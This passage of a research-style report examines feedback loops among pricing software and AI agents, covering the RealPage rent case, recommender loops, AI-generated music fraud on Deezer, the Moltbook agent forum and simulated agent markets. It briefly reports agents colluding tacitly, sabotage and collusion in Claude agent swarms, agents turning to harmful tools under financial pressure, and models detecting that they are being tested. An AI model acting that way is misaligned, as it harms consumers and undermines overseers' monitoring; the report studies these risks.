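Mandatory price reporting made the effect detectable, but it may also have helped cause it. Clark and Ershov point out that the same disclosure lets pricing algorithms collect training data and monitor rivals perfectly. An authority could instead collect prices immediately and publish them after a delay. But drivers could then no longer use apps to compare current prices, and station operators could still see the prices posted across the road.

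The reporting rule also did not ensure that anyone would look for this pattern. Four economists, rather than the authority that held the data, wrote the study, and the first draft of the study appeared three years after the software became widely available. They spent much of their effort working out who had adopted the software, which a question on a form could have settled. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software.

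### RealPage

Much less data is public for apartment rents. Anyone can look up an advertised rent, but not the rent a tenant agreed to pay, the renewal offers, or how many apartments in a building are empty. RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, had this information for many competing landlords. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that two RealPage products used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to other landlords.

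This gave RealPage as wide a view of the market as many venues have. But its customers were landlords who wanted more revenue, so it had no commercial reason to treat rising rents as a problem. Renters did have a reason to, but they lacked the data. An investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, made the matter public in October 2022. Renters then filed a wave of lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

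The federal government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers in January 2025. They alleged that the landlords had unlawfully shared sensitive data and agreed to use software that aligned their rents. They also objected to "guardrails", rules that overrode the software's model and tended to push rents up. For example, suppose a program may raise a rent by up to 5% at a time but lower it by only 2%. A rise in demand could take a $1,000 rent to $1,050, but when demand fell back, the next cut would bring it down only to $1,029.

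RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025. The settlement bars its software from using competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Any limits on rent increases and decreases must be symmetrical, and a court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, and WSOC-TV reported that it did not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing.

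These terms should weaken the loop through RealPage's confidential data, because old data can't pass this month's rent increase from one landlord to the next. But the software may still use public information, including competitors' advertised rents, so RealPage's customers are in much the same position as the German petrol stations, whose programs needed only public prices.

Several other cases continue. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters. Under those settlements, five attorneys general may still seek fines and injunctions, but not damages on behalf of residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states disputes RealPage's argument that its settlement with the Justice Department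 leaves nothing to decide in their claims. The judge in the District of Columbia's case has cancelled the jury trial date set for March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

### What an authority can prove

A violation of competition law generally requires an agreement between firms. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own doesn't break the law in most jurisdictions, even if prices then rise. Authorities look for messages and meetings because high prices can have many causes and they can't inspect a pricing rule that exists only in a manager's head.

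In the RealPage case, the government found agreements in the landlords' contracts with the vendor. In a July 2026 filing about one landlord, Willow Bridge, the US Department of Justice treated licensing the software as part of an agreement to align prices, because the landlords understood its likely effect. This seems a reasonable approach to a vendor that pools rivals' data. However, RealPage settled the federal case against it, so no trial tested the argument.

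The argument also depends on the sellers sharing a vendor, so it wouldn't apply to two petrol stations with software from different companies. Two sellers that happen to use the same general-purpose language model do share a vendor, but the vendor might not pool their data or promise to align their prices, and neither seller necessarily knows what the other uses.

Recent state laws have a similar limit. New York's, in force since December 2025, targets software that pools data from several landlords to recommend rents. California's, in force since January 2026, covers all industries and makes it easier to bring a case. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone into following the algorithm's recommendations. Independent agents can learn to keep prices high without an agreement or coercion.

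Some economists therefore propose that authorities target the pricing rule itself. Clark and Ershov argue that algorithms make this feasible because an authority can read the rule in the code. This works for a repricing script, but it is much less promising for a language-model agent, whose response to a price cut isn't written down anywhere.

An authority could instead test such an agent by placing it in a simulated market, cutting the rival's price, and recording how the agent responds. Matching the cut would be weak evidence, since competitive sellers do that too. The evidence would be stronger if the agent matched the cut, kept its price low for a few rounds, and then returned to a high price once the rival did. Fish and colleagues have shown that researchers can rewind and rerun agents in this way. But the result may depend on the simulated rival, as the experiments with mixed pairs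 suggest, and the authority would need the same model, instructions and notes that the firm used.

Another option is to shift the burden of proof to firms. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, firms in cases of prohibited conduct might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed. US officials are also pressing firms to understand their own software. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

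Firms also have legal reasons not to discuss their pricing algorithms. In 2023, the law firm Winston & Strawn advised clients not to disclose anything publicly about them, because regulators or plaintiffs could treat the disclosure as communication with competitors.

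## Recommender systems and agents on the open internet

Agents react to attention as well as to prices. Streaming services, video sites and online shops run recommender systems, programs that use records of past clicks to choose what to show each person. A song that does well reaches more listeners, which helps it do better still. Once software also makes the songs, programs from several operators take part in the loop:

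1. The platform trains its recommender on what people clicked, played or bought.
2. The recommender shows the popular items to more people.
3. Some of those people click, partly because the item was in front of them.
4. Producers' programs read the play counts and generate more items like the popular ones.
5. The platform retrains the recommender on the new clicks, and the cycle repeats.

The platform runs the recommender and logs the clicks, so it can measure most of this by itself. But it can't see how producers' programs decide what to make, or what those programs learn from other platforms.

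### The loop inside one platform

The gain depends on how much the recommender amplifies a lead and how often people follow its suggestions. Suppose songs in one style are 1 percentage point above their usual share of plays, and the retrained recommender gives them a 2-point lead in the plays it controls. If listeners take 40% of their songs from recommendations and choose the rest as they always have, the overall lead shrinks to 0.8 points and eventually fades. If they take 60%, it grows to 1.2 points and keeps growing.

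*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) builds this split into a simulation and calls the first share the adoption rate. With that probability, a simulated user picks from the recommender's ranked list, favouring items with high scores. Otherwise, the user picks from a wider set according to a separate model of their tastes. The recommender and the taste model both start from records of real users.

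*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulates an online shop that regularly retrains its recommender on its customers' latest purchases. This feedback loop led each customer to buy a wider range of items, but with most types of recommender it also concentrated total sales on a small set of items.

These two results are compatible. Suppose four shoppers each buy only their own favourite item, so each item has a quarter of all sales. A recommender persuades all four to spend half their purchases on the same fifth item. Each shopper now buys two items instead of one, but the fifth item has half of all sales. A platform operator who checked only the variety in each customer's purchases would think things were improving.

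Simulations like these show what a loop can do, but they don't measure how strong it is on a real platform. The same paper describes the evidence on such effects as sparse and often contradictory. Simulation results depend a lot on how the simulated users behave. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates users with language-model agents that have a persona and a memory, instead of the usual formulas. These agents are probably more lifelike, but if they accept suggestions more readily than people do, the simulated gain will be too high.

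Outside researchers rely on simulation largely because they can't experiment on a live platform, but the platform's operator could keep an old version of the recommender in place for a random group of users and compare what they play with what everyone else plays. This applies the freezing test from earlier to one link of the loop.

### Loops through producers and other platforms

That experiment can miss a loop that also runs through other companies. Suppose songs in one style are one percentage point above their usual share on two platforms, and each platform's recommender alone would shrink that excess to 0.6 points. Producers' programs read the charts on both platforms. For each point of excess on one platform, they upload enough similar songs to the other to add 0.5 points there. The excess then grows to 1.1 points on both platforms, then to 1.21, and so on.

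If either platform tested its own recommender, it would find a gain of 0.6 and have no reason to worry. The extra growth would look like a change in public taste. To find the real cause, someone would need both platforms' play counts and a way to recognise the same producers on each.

If a producer pays for bots to play its songs, a recommender trained on those plays will promote the songs to real listeners, unless the platform filters the bots out first.

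### Music streaming

Deezer, a French streaming service, has published more about AI-generated uploads than most platforms. The October company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Earlier counts come from Michigan Public (2025) and The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026).

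| Date | AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 10,000 | |
| August 2025 | Nearly 30,000 | About 20% |
| April 2026 | About 75,000 | 44% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If 85% were still fraudulent, real listeners playing these tracks would account for less than half a percent of all Deezer streams.

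In this kind of fraud, someone uploads tracks and has automated accounts play them to collect royalties. The 85% figure is not evidence of a runaway loop, because the fake plays don't trigger more plays. If 1,000 accounts each play a track 100 times a day, the total is 100,000 plays a day, regardless of what anyone else's software does.

Fraud could become part of a feedback loop in two ways. Fake plays could push a track into recommendations, where real listeners would find it and add their own plays. The fraudster could also reinvest the royalties. If every €1 spent on tracks and fake accounts brought in €1.20, the operation could grow by 20% each round until the platform noticed.

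Deezer removes the AI-generated tracks it detects from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, more than 42 million of them between January 2025 and August 2026. It also excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from royalty payments. In July 2026 it announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for several months, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*.

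Uploads kept rising anyway, so Deezer's own recommendations probably don't drive them. A producer who can make a track for almost nothing may upload it everywhere and hope that another service pays. In that case, the uploads to Deezer result from incentives on other services, which Deezer can do little to change.

AI-generated uploads grew by roughly 15% a month from early 2025 to April 2026, but by only about 3% a month from then to October. The slowdown is weak evidence against a runaway loop, though producers could instead have switched to tools that Deezer's detector misses.

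Deezer's detector recognises output from the most widely used music generators, such as Suno and Udio. Deezer says it can add almost any similar tool if it has examples to learn from, and that the detector is getting better at catching music from tools it has no examples of. In 2025 its researchers acknowledged that the detector covered only certain kinds of generator and could be evaded. Its counts of AI-generated music are therefore probably too low. A producer whose tracks disappear from recommendations also has a reason to try another generator.

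Deezer has only indirect evidence about rival services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

The 57% includes listeners with only one AI-generated track, so it could be high even if such tracks were rare. If only about 0.2% of all saved songs were AI-generated, and those songs were spread evenly among listeners, someone with 400 saved songs would have about a 57% chance of having at least one. People who switch to Deezer may also differ from those who stay with its rivals.

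Deezer also offers a free scanner that checks playlists from any streaming service, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After licensing its AI detection tech to the music industry*. The scanner covers only people who choose to use it, and a playlist doesn't show how the listener found a song. It may have been through a rival's recommender, a friend or a search, and only the first would be part of a recommender loop.

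Deezer has better reasons than most platforms to look for this. Fake streams take money from the pool it shares among musicians, and it sells its detector to other companies. Those sales also give it an interest in publishing alarming numbers, but they could help with monitoring. If several services used the same detector and compared daily totals, they could check whether a hit on one was followed by a burst of similar uploads on the others, without sharing any listener's data.

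### What outside researchers can obtain

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data that platforms would otherwise keep private. This route covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU, including TikTok, X and Temu, but not Deezer, which has far fewer.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two kinds of access to platform data. They apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts and view counts. For internal data, they need "vetted" status and must show that they are studying a systemic risk in the EU. The Irish regulator tells applicants to check first whether public data would be enough (Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*).

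Researchers apply for a platform's internal data through an EU portal, and the application goes to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator reviews the application and, if satisfied, sends the request to the platform, as *Regulating pressing systemic risks* describes. Researchers get only the data that is necessary and proportionate for the study, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access* by the Croatian regulator HAKOM. If the platform doesn't comply, the European Commission is responsible for enforcement.

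In principle, a researcher studying recommender loops could ask for records of which plays followed a recommendation, when the platform retrained its system, and how popular items changed afterwards. They could use these records to estimate the adoption rate and the gain instead of assuming them.

In practice, the process has been slow. It opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access. To help later applicants, Goanta and Iamnitchi described their own rejected request in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026).

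Some delay is normal for a new procedure, and the Commission has shown some willingness to enforce the rules on public data, including by fining X. But even if the procedure ran well, it would help people study loops after the fact, not catch them. A loop that doubled every month would have grown more than a hundredfold in the seven months between the start of the process and that count.

The law is also poorly suited to studying loops that cross platforms. A researcher would need matching records from several platforms for the same weeks, and any platform below the size threshold could leave a gap in the data.

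### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum on which only AI agents are supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026 and had over 150,000 registered agents within three days. Agents there appeared to found a religion, write manifestos against humanity and invent a private language, which looked like an unintended content loop.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) examined 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from Moltbook's first two weeks and concluded that people were behind most of the material that went viral. The study uses timing to detect human involvement. Moltbook agents normally wake up on a fixed schedule, every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person who tells an agent to post immediately disrupts that schedule.

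For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the time between posts by the average time between posts. An account that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li treats as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced started with a clearly autonomous agent.

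Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which is consistent with people actively running them. However, signs of human involvement in the text of the posts were not associated with the timing scores. Li takes this to mean that the two measure different things, but it could also mean that one of them doesn't work well.

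The conversations were far from running away. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post and only 6.2% to another comment, so the average comment drew about 0.06 replies, far below the one reply per comment that would keep a conversation going. The features of a post that Li tracked also lost more than half their strength with each further level of replies. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that agents returned only 3.3% of interactions, compared with 22–60% on human platforms.

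Habits could also spread between agents without replies, because agents read the feed and then write new posts. The evidence conflicts. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and converged on the norms of their communities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that feedback did little to change agents' behaviour and that their influence on one another was short-lived.

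Four accounts produced 32% of all comments on Moltbook, often posting within a second of one another. The site had started with no limit on how often an agent could post, but once it noticed the activity and intervened, the four accounts' share fell to 0.5%.

Outsiders had no good way to know how many independent parties were involved, since all the replies to a post could have come from one owner's agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz could trace the site's agents to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each, only because Moltbook had left its database exposed (Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*). They also found that people could post while posing as agents.

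In March 2026 Meta agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Meta has much more experience with fake accounts than Moltbook's founders, so the site may become easier to monitor.

### Agents that meet without a venue

Moltbook had an owner who could read every post and shut the site down. In the open internet environments described earlier, agents also affect one another through shared tools, public registries and reputation scores, often without a company as intermediary.

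Reid and colleagues describe how a feedback loop could form on the open internet. Many agents act independently on a public signal, and each action becomes part of the signal that the next agent reads. For example, an agent with a good reputation score attracts more business, which generates more ratings and raises its score further, whether or not its work is good. The loop is the same as in a recommender system, except that no platform logs the clicks.

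AI is also starting to write the tools these agents use. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute research that found signs of AI authorship in 6% of the servers offering tools to agents in early 2025, and in 62% a year later. If agents favour popular tools and coding agents write more tools like them, the production step of the loop is already partly automatic. These figures don't show that such a loop exists, and Reid and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed agents reshaping their own infrastructure at scale.

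If a runaway feedback loop did form between agents run by different operators, it would be hard to find. A registry may record how often agents fetch a tool but not what they do with it, and nobody yet runs the population-level monitoring that could provide this information.

### Building agent markets deliberately

One response is to create a venue for agents before they spread widely. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by their permeability, meaning how much events inside affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect the default to be an unplanned, highly permeable economy, in which something like the 2010 flash crash could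 spread to ordinary business.

They propose designing these markets deliberately and controlling what passes between them and the rest of the economy. For instance, agents could trade in their own currency and exchange it for ordinary money under set rules and some human oversight. If agents could together convert at most $1 million a day, a crash inside the market could pull no more than that out through the exchange each day, however fast the agents traded.

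A tighter border can also stop some loops. Suppose a disturbance has a gain of 0.7 inside the market, and a route out into the human economy and back adds 0.5, for a total of 1.2. If the border lets only half of any effect through in each direction, the outside route adds just 0.125 and the total falls to 0.825, so the disturbance dies out. But a loop with a gain of 1.2 entirely inside the market would keep growing, and the border would only limit who gets hurt.

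Tomašev and colleagues suggest three layers of oversight for feedback loops inside a market of AI agents. AI overseers would monitor the market in real time and flag anomalies. Automated systems would then place temporary holds on accounts or transactions, and human experts would review only the most serious or unusual cases. All three layers would depend on a tamper-proof record of every agent's actions.

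Such a record would be a big improvement on anything available for agents today. The market's operator could see who traded with whom, in what order and at what price, and could link an agent's actions to an accountable owner. Tomašev and colleagues also want payments to follow contributions, so if one agent relied on three others to finish a job, the record would show the whole chain, which is close to a map of which agents depend on which. The record would not show what an agent had read elsewhere before it acted, so it would miss part of a loop that passed through a public web page.

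To protect users' privacy, Tomašev and colleagues also recommend cryptographic proofs that make it hard for observers to link an agent's activities over time. This would make feedback loops harder to detect, because finding one requires linking those activities. The market could perhaps give its overseers special access, but they would then hold a detailed record of what millions of people's agents were doing, which many users would reasonably dislike.

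The proposal has other drawbacks, which Tomašev and colleagues discuss but do not quantify. Someone would have to build and pay for the identity system, the ledger and the overseers. The borders would make the market less useful, and sealing it completely would make it useless. It might also be necessary to outlaw transactions with unregistered agents.

The hardest problem is probably getting operators to join an approved market. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor controls how permeable an agent economy is. An operator that finds the approved market slow or expensive can send its agents to trade on the open internet, unless the law or its customers stop it. Operators with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave, so a voluntary market might end up with good records of the agents that least need monitoring.

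Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend starting with small supervised trials in which agents manage, for example, a university campus's energy or a city's delivery vehicles. In such a trial, one authority can require every agent to take part. The authority could also deliberately introduce a small disturbance and measure whether it grows, which is much harder in a market people already depend on.

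## Experiments with markets of language-model agents

In a simulated market, researchers can introduce a disturbance without endangering anyone's business. They can also rewind the market and rerun it with one change, such as a different language model behind the agents. And they have a complete record of what every agent did. Simulations could therefore show whether loops form among agents built from current models, what raises or lowers the loop gain, and whether a monitor with full records would notice a loop early.

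The experiments so far provide much more evidence about what changes the feedback gain than about how to detect runaway feedback early. Some simulated markets amplify shocks, while others hardly respond to them.

### Agents that trade for people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings in a Slack channel. A program called on the agents in random order, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal without asking the employee it represented. The agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in one week, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*.

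Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about what they like to read. Each employee's agent then bargained with the other employees' agents. Participants also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented.

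Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's bargaining results more than the instructions did. An agent's behaviour may therefore change more when the provider replaces the underlying model than when the operator rewrites the instructions.

Neither market offered much opportunity for a feedback loop. Most of the items were probably one of a kind, whereas the fly-book loop needed two sellers who repriced the same title every day.

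Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested a setting closer to online shopping, in which 100 customer agents looked for services from 300 business agents. The customer agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Although this is a shared bias rather than a feedback loop, it would reward businesses for answering faster, which would leave people less time to notice a loop if one formed.

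### A town that barely reacted

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 language-model agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and those who owned a business could set its prices and wages. A standard run lasted two simulated weeks, and the ledger accounted for every rupee.

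The main test compared runs with few tourists to runs in which tourists arrived 12 times as often:

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that traded | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per trading business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | |

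The extra demand raised businesses' revenue but did not spread further. The small differences in wages and repricing could easily be chance. Even if the wage difference is real, workers got less than one rupee of every extra hundred that businesses took in.

Money given directly to the agents hardly circulated either. In another set of runs, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, and nearly two weeks later they still held 96.7% of the money. Regmi and colleagues estimate that the agents spent 3–4% of the windfall, whereas human households typically spend 20–50%.

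These figures give a rough gain for the loop in which customers' spending becomes wages and wages become more spending. About 0.7% of extra revenue went to wages, and agents spent about 3.5% of any extra money, so the gain was about 0.007 × 0.035, or 0.0002, and a disturbance would almost vanish in one round.

The simulated town was calm, but it also lacked some of the negative feedback that usually corrects problems. In a real town, higher prices would turn some tourists away, and higher wages would attract workers to the busiest cafés. The result therefore does not prove that such economies are safe.

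The design may also partly explain the low gain. Every menu started with prices on it, and owners had to think of changing them. They did so about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues suggest that reminding owners that they could raise wages might restore the missing link, but they didn't test this. The idea seems plausible, since one sentence in the instructions was enough to raise prices substantially in Fish and colleagues' experiments.

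Replacing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b left the typical agent 23% poorer, and 62% more agents moved from one fifth of the wealth ranking to another. For each outcome compared, the direction of the change was the same in all nine matched pairs of runs. The share of economic actions that failed also doubled, so some of the difference may reflect trouble carrying out actions more than economic judgement. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though only six pairs of runs tested this.

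One result resembles the retry storms described earlier. The agents kept inviting one another to talk, and 95–97% of the invitations failed, mostly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could join. The limit kept conversations from multiplying, but in one run agents received the same plain error message 3,894 times without any measurable change in how often they tried.

### Speculators that learn to make bubbles

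An agent can also learn to profit from a loop that other traders create. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes two simulations he built with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. The agents in both are Q-learners, like those in the early pricing experiments, not language models.

In the first simulation, the agents receive information about an asset's value and decide how heavily to trade on it. Heavy trading by one agent reduces the others' profits, so a cartel would trade lightly. The agents learned to trade lightly without communicating, but only when the market contained either little random trading or a lot of it.

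When there was little random trading, an agent that traded heavily moved the price noticeably, and the others responded by trading heavily too. When there was a lot, agents stopped trading heavily after a few bad results and didn't resume. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In both cases, the market became less liquid and its prices less informative.

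The second simulation is more relevant to runaway loops. Its agents can plan, anticipating how a trade now will change the market later. The market contains trend followers, who buy after a price rise and sell after a fall. When the asset's true value goes up, the agents together buy enough to push the price above it. The trend followers buy as well, and the agents then sell at a profit as the price falls back.

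*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two reasons such a scheme should be hard to sustain. Once a large bubble exists, each agent is better off abandoning the plan. If no large bubble appears, the other agents have no good way to punish whoever spoiled it. The agents still learned to coordinate, without messages or shared intention, by following rules triggered by certain price movements.

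The agents settled on this destabilising strategy when trend following was strong. Strong trend following makes the strategy far more profitable because it amplifies the price rise caused by the agents' own purchases. As a simplified example, suppose those purchases raise the price by $2. If trend followers respond to every $1 rise by buying enough to add another 20 cents, the price rises by $2.50 in total. If they add 80 cents instead, it rises by $10.

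The gain in both cases is below 1, so trend followers alone would never cause a runaway loop. A monitor that flagged only gains above 1 would therefore miss a market that was badly exposed to manipulation.

However, the researchers put the trend followers into the market themselves. The simulation shows that learning agents can find and exploit a feedback loop, but it is not evidence that they create such loops on their own. The earlier objection that Q-learning takes too long to train may also apply.

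### Language-model traders

Language models seem less prone than people to creating price bubbles, at least in simple markets. In a classic laboratory experiment, people trade an asset whose true value they know, and often bid its price far above that value before the price collapses. Henning, Ojha and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in 2025. According to the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), some markets contained 20 copies of one model, all with the same prompt and the goal of maximising profit, and others mixed several models. Prices generally stayed near the true value, and any bubbles were small.

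This is mildly reassuring about model monoculture, because 20 copies of one model with one prompt are about as similar as traders can get. But these traders knew what the asset was worth. A share in a real company has no agreed value, and agents that share a model may all make the same mistake when they estimate what it is worth. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, warns that models trained on similar financial texts could produce correlated trades and sell at the same moment. It presents this as a plausible mechanism, not one that researchers have measured in a market.

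Other simulations do produce booms and crashes. In TwinMarket, which the 2025 survey also covers, language-model agents trade according to explicit beliefs and intentions. Prices go through boom-bust cycles and information-driven crashes. They also show volatility clustering, meaning turbulent days tend to follow one another.

*Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) added language-model traders to a market of conventional simulated traders. In real markets, shares near their all-time high tend to earn lower returns afterwards. The mixed market reproduced this pattern, which the conventional traders alone had not.

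Both simulations aim to reproduce how real markets behave, and the second explicitly uses language models as stand-ins for human investors. Their booms may therefore reveal more about how well a model imitates people than about how a firm's trading agent would act. But the second study also found that some models' reluctance to take losses depended on reference points such as the purchase price or the record high, and this may also be true of firms' trading agents. If thousands of agents used the same record high, many could change their behaviour at the same price, much as clustered stop orders trigger together.

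In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested a different feedback loop, a run on a mutual fund. An investor who withdraws early can harm those who stay. Suppose 100 investors have $100 each in a fund, and selling assets in a hurry loses 20% of their value. If 50 investors withdraw their $5,000, the fund has to sell $6,250 worth of assets, which leaves $75 for each of the others and gives them more reason to withdraw too.

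An interview with Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) explains that the researchers count withdrawals as fragility when economic conditions don't justify them. When the fund's assets might default, Q-learning investors withdrew too often and made the fund more fragile. Language-model investors understood the situation better but held differing beliefs, so they coordinated less well and were harder to predict. During a panic, a supervisor might prefer language-model investors because they are less likely to all withdraw at once, but would find it harder to set a sensible alarm threshold for them.

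### Project Logos

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, launched Project Logos with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated financial market in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers. The central banks want to learn how these agents interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. They worry that widespread use of the same models could make financial decisions more alike.

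The project will compare the agents with managers that follow fixed rules, keeping all other conditions the same. Fixed-rule managers are a useful baseline because researchers know exactly how they respond to a price change. If the market swings more with language-model managers, the difference must come from the agents.

Correlated decisions are a form of herding, so the project could answer its main question without measuring a feedback loop. To measure a loop, the researchers have to let the managers' trades move the prices the managers read next. They could then apply the price-freezing test described earlier by running the simulation twice on the same news, once with live prices and once with fixed prices.

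BIS lists the project as ongoing on a page last updated on 4 June 2026, the day of the launch, and gives no results there.

### Why the results differ

| Simulated market | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pokhara town | 100 language-model agents | Revenue rose with demand, but wages and prices hardly moved |
| Speculators and trend followers | Q-learning agents that plan | Prices overshot and then fell back |
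| Asset with a known value | 20 copies of one language model, or a mix | Prices stayed near the true value |
| TwinMarket | Language-model agents with explicit beliefs | Booms, busts and crashes |
| Mutual fund | Q-learning or language-model investors | Q-learning investors withdrew too often, and language-model investors were less predictable |

Much of the difference comes from the markets' rules. The speculators faced trend followers who were certain to amplify any price rise, while the town's prices changed only when an owner changed them. A researcher could probably make either market behave like the other by changing those two features and leaving the agents as they were.

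Within a given market, the model and instructions can still matter a great deal. In the town, replacing the model changed every outcome that the researchers compared. In Project Swap, the model mattered more than the instructions, while in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, changing only the wording of the instructions changed prices. These findings are compatible, because the instructions may have differed more in one experiment than in the other. But the claim that language-model agents are stable traders is too general to test unless it specifies the model, the instructions and the market.

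Agents can also fail as a group without a runaway loop. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in swarms of Claude agents, and warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into bad outcomes for the whole system. In *Claude Coke* (2026), Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents. Many of the businesses went bankrupt after ordinary coordination failures, and financial pressure then changed which tools the agents chose from a set that included harmful ones. A monitor that looked only for accelerating prices could miss all of these problems.

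### How far the results carry over

Goldstein argues that experiments with AI agents are more credible guides to real markets than experiments with people, because the agents don't know whether they are in a laboratory. This seems right for Q-learning agents, which only keep a table of expected payoffs, but a language model can sometimes tell from its instructions that it is in a test. Results from either kind of agent may also not carry over to real markets, because the agents' strategies depend on who else is in the market, and a simulation may have left out the traders or rules that matter most.

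A more basic problem is that one experimenter runs all the agents. They usually share a prompt, a model and a start date, whereas real operators choose different models, set different limits and step in at different times. A simulation with identical agents therefore tends to exaggerate herding. In the earlier example of 120 trading agents, giving a quarter of them a different model halved the gain.

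Simulations can also miss runaway feedback, because researchers tend to design sensible agents. If someone had simulated the used-book market in 2010, they would probably have included sellers who undercut one another but left out the seller whose rule pushed the gain above 1, because that seller, if Eisen is right, advertised books it didn't have.

Researchers can't easily fix this by copying the real mix of agents because, as Goldstein notes, no data are available on which traders use which algorithms. Regulators may be able to collect such data. Without them, researchers have to guess the mix, even in a very detailed simulation.

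Real markets will also include human traders for some time. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts*, reports that human traders expect to stay in work for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. They have an obvious interest in that forecast, but it suggests that experiments with only agents test a later stage than the one firms are entering. Goldstein, Dou and Ji are now working on a simulation that mixes human traders with algorithms.

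Short experiments can miss slow feedback loops. At a gain of 1.05 per round, a disturbance grows about 2.7-fold in 20 rounds, which random variation could easily mask, but about 130-fold in 100 rounds. The markets in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), a study of bubbles among language-model traders, ran for 20 rounds.

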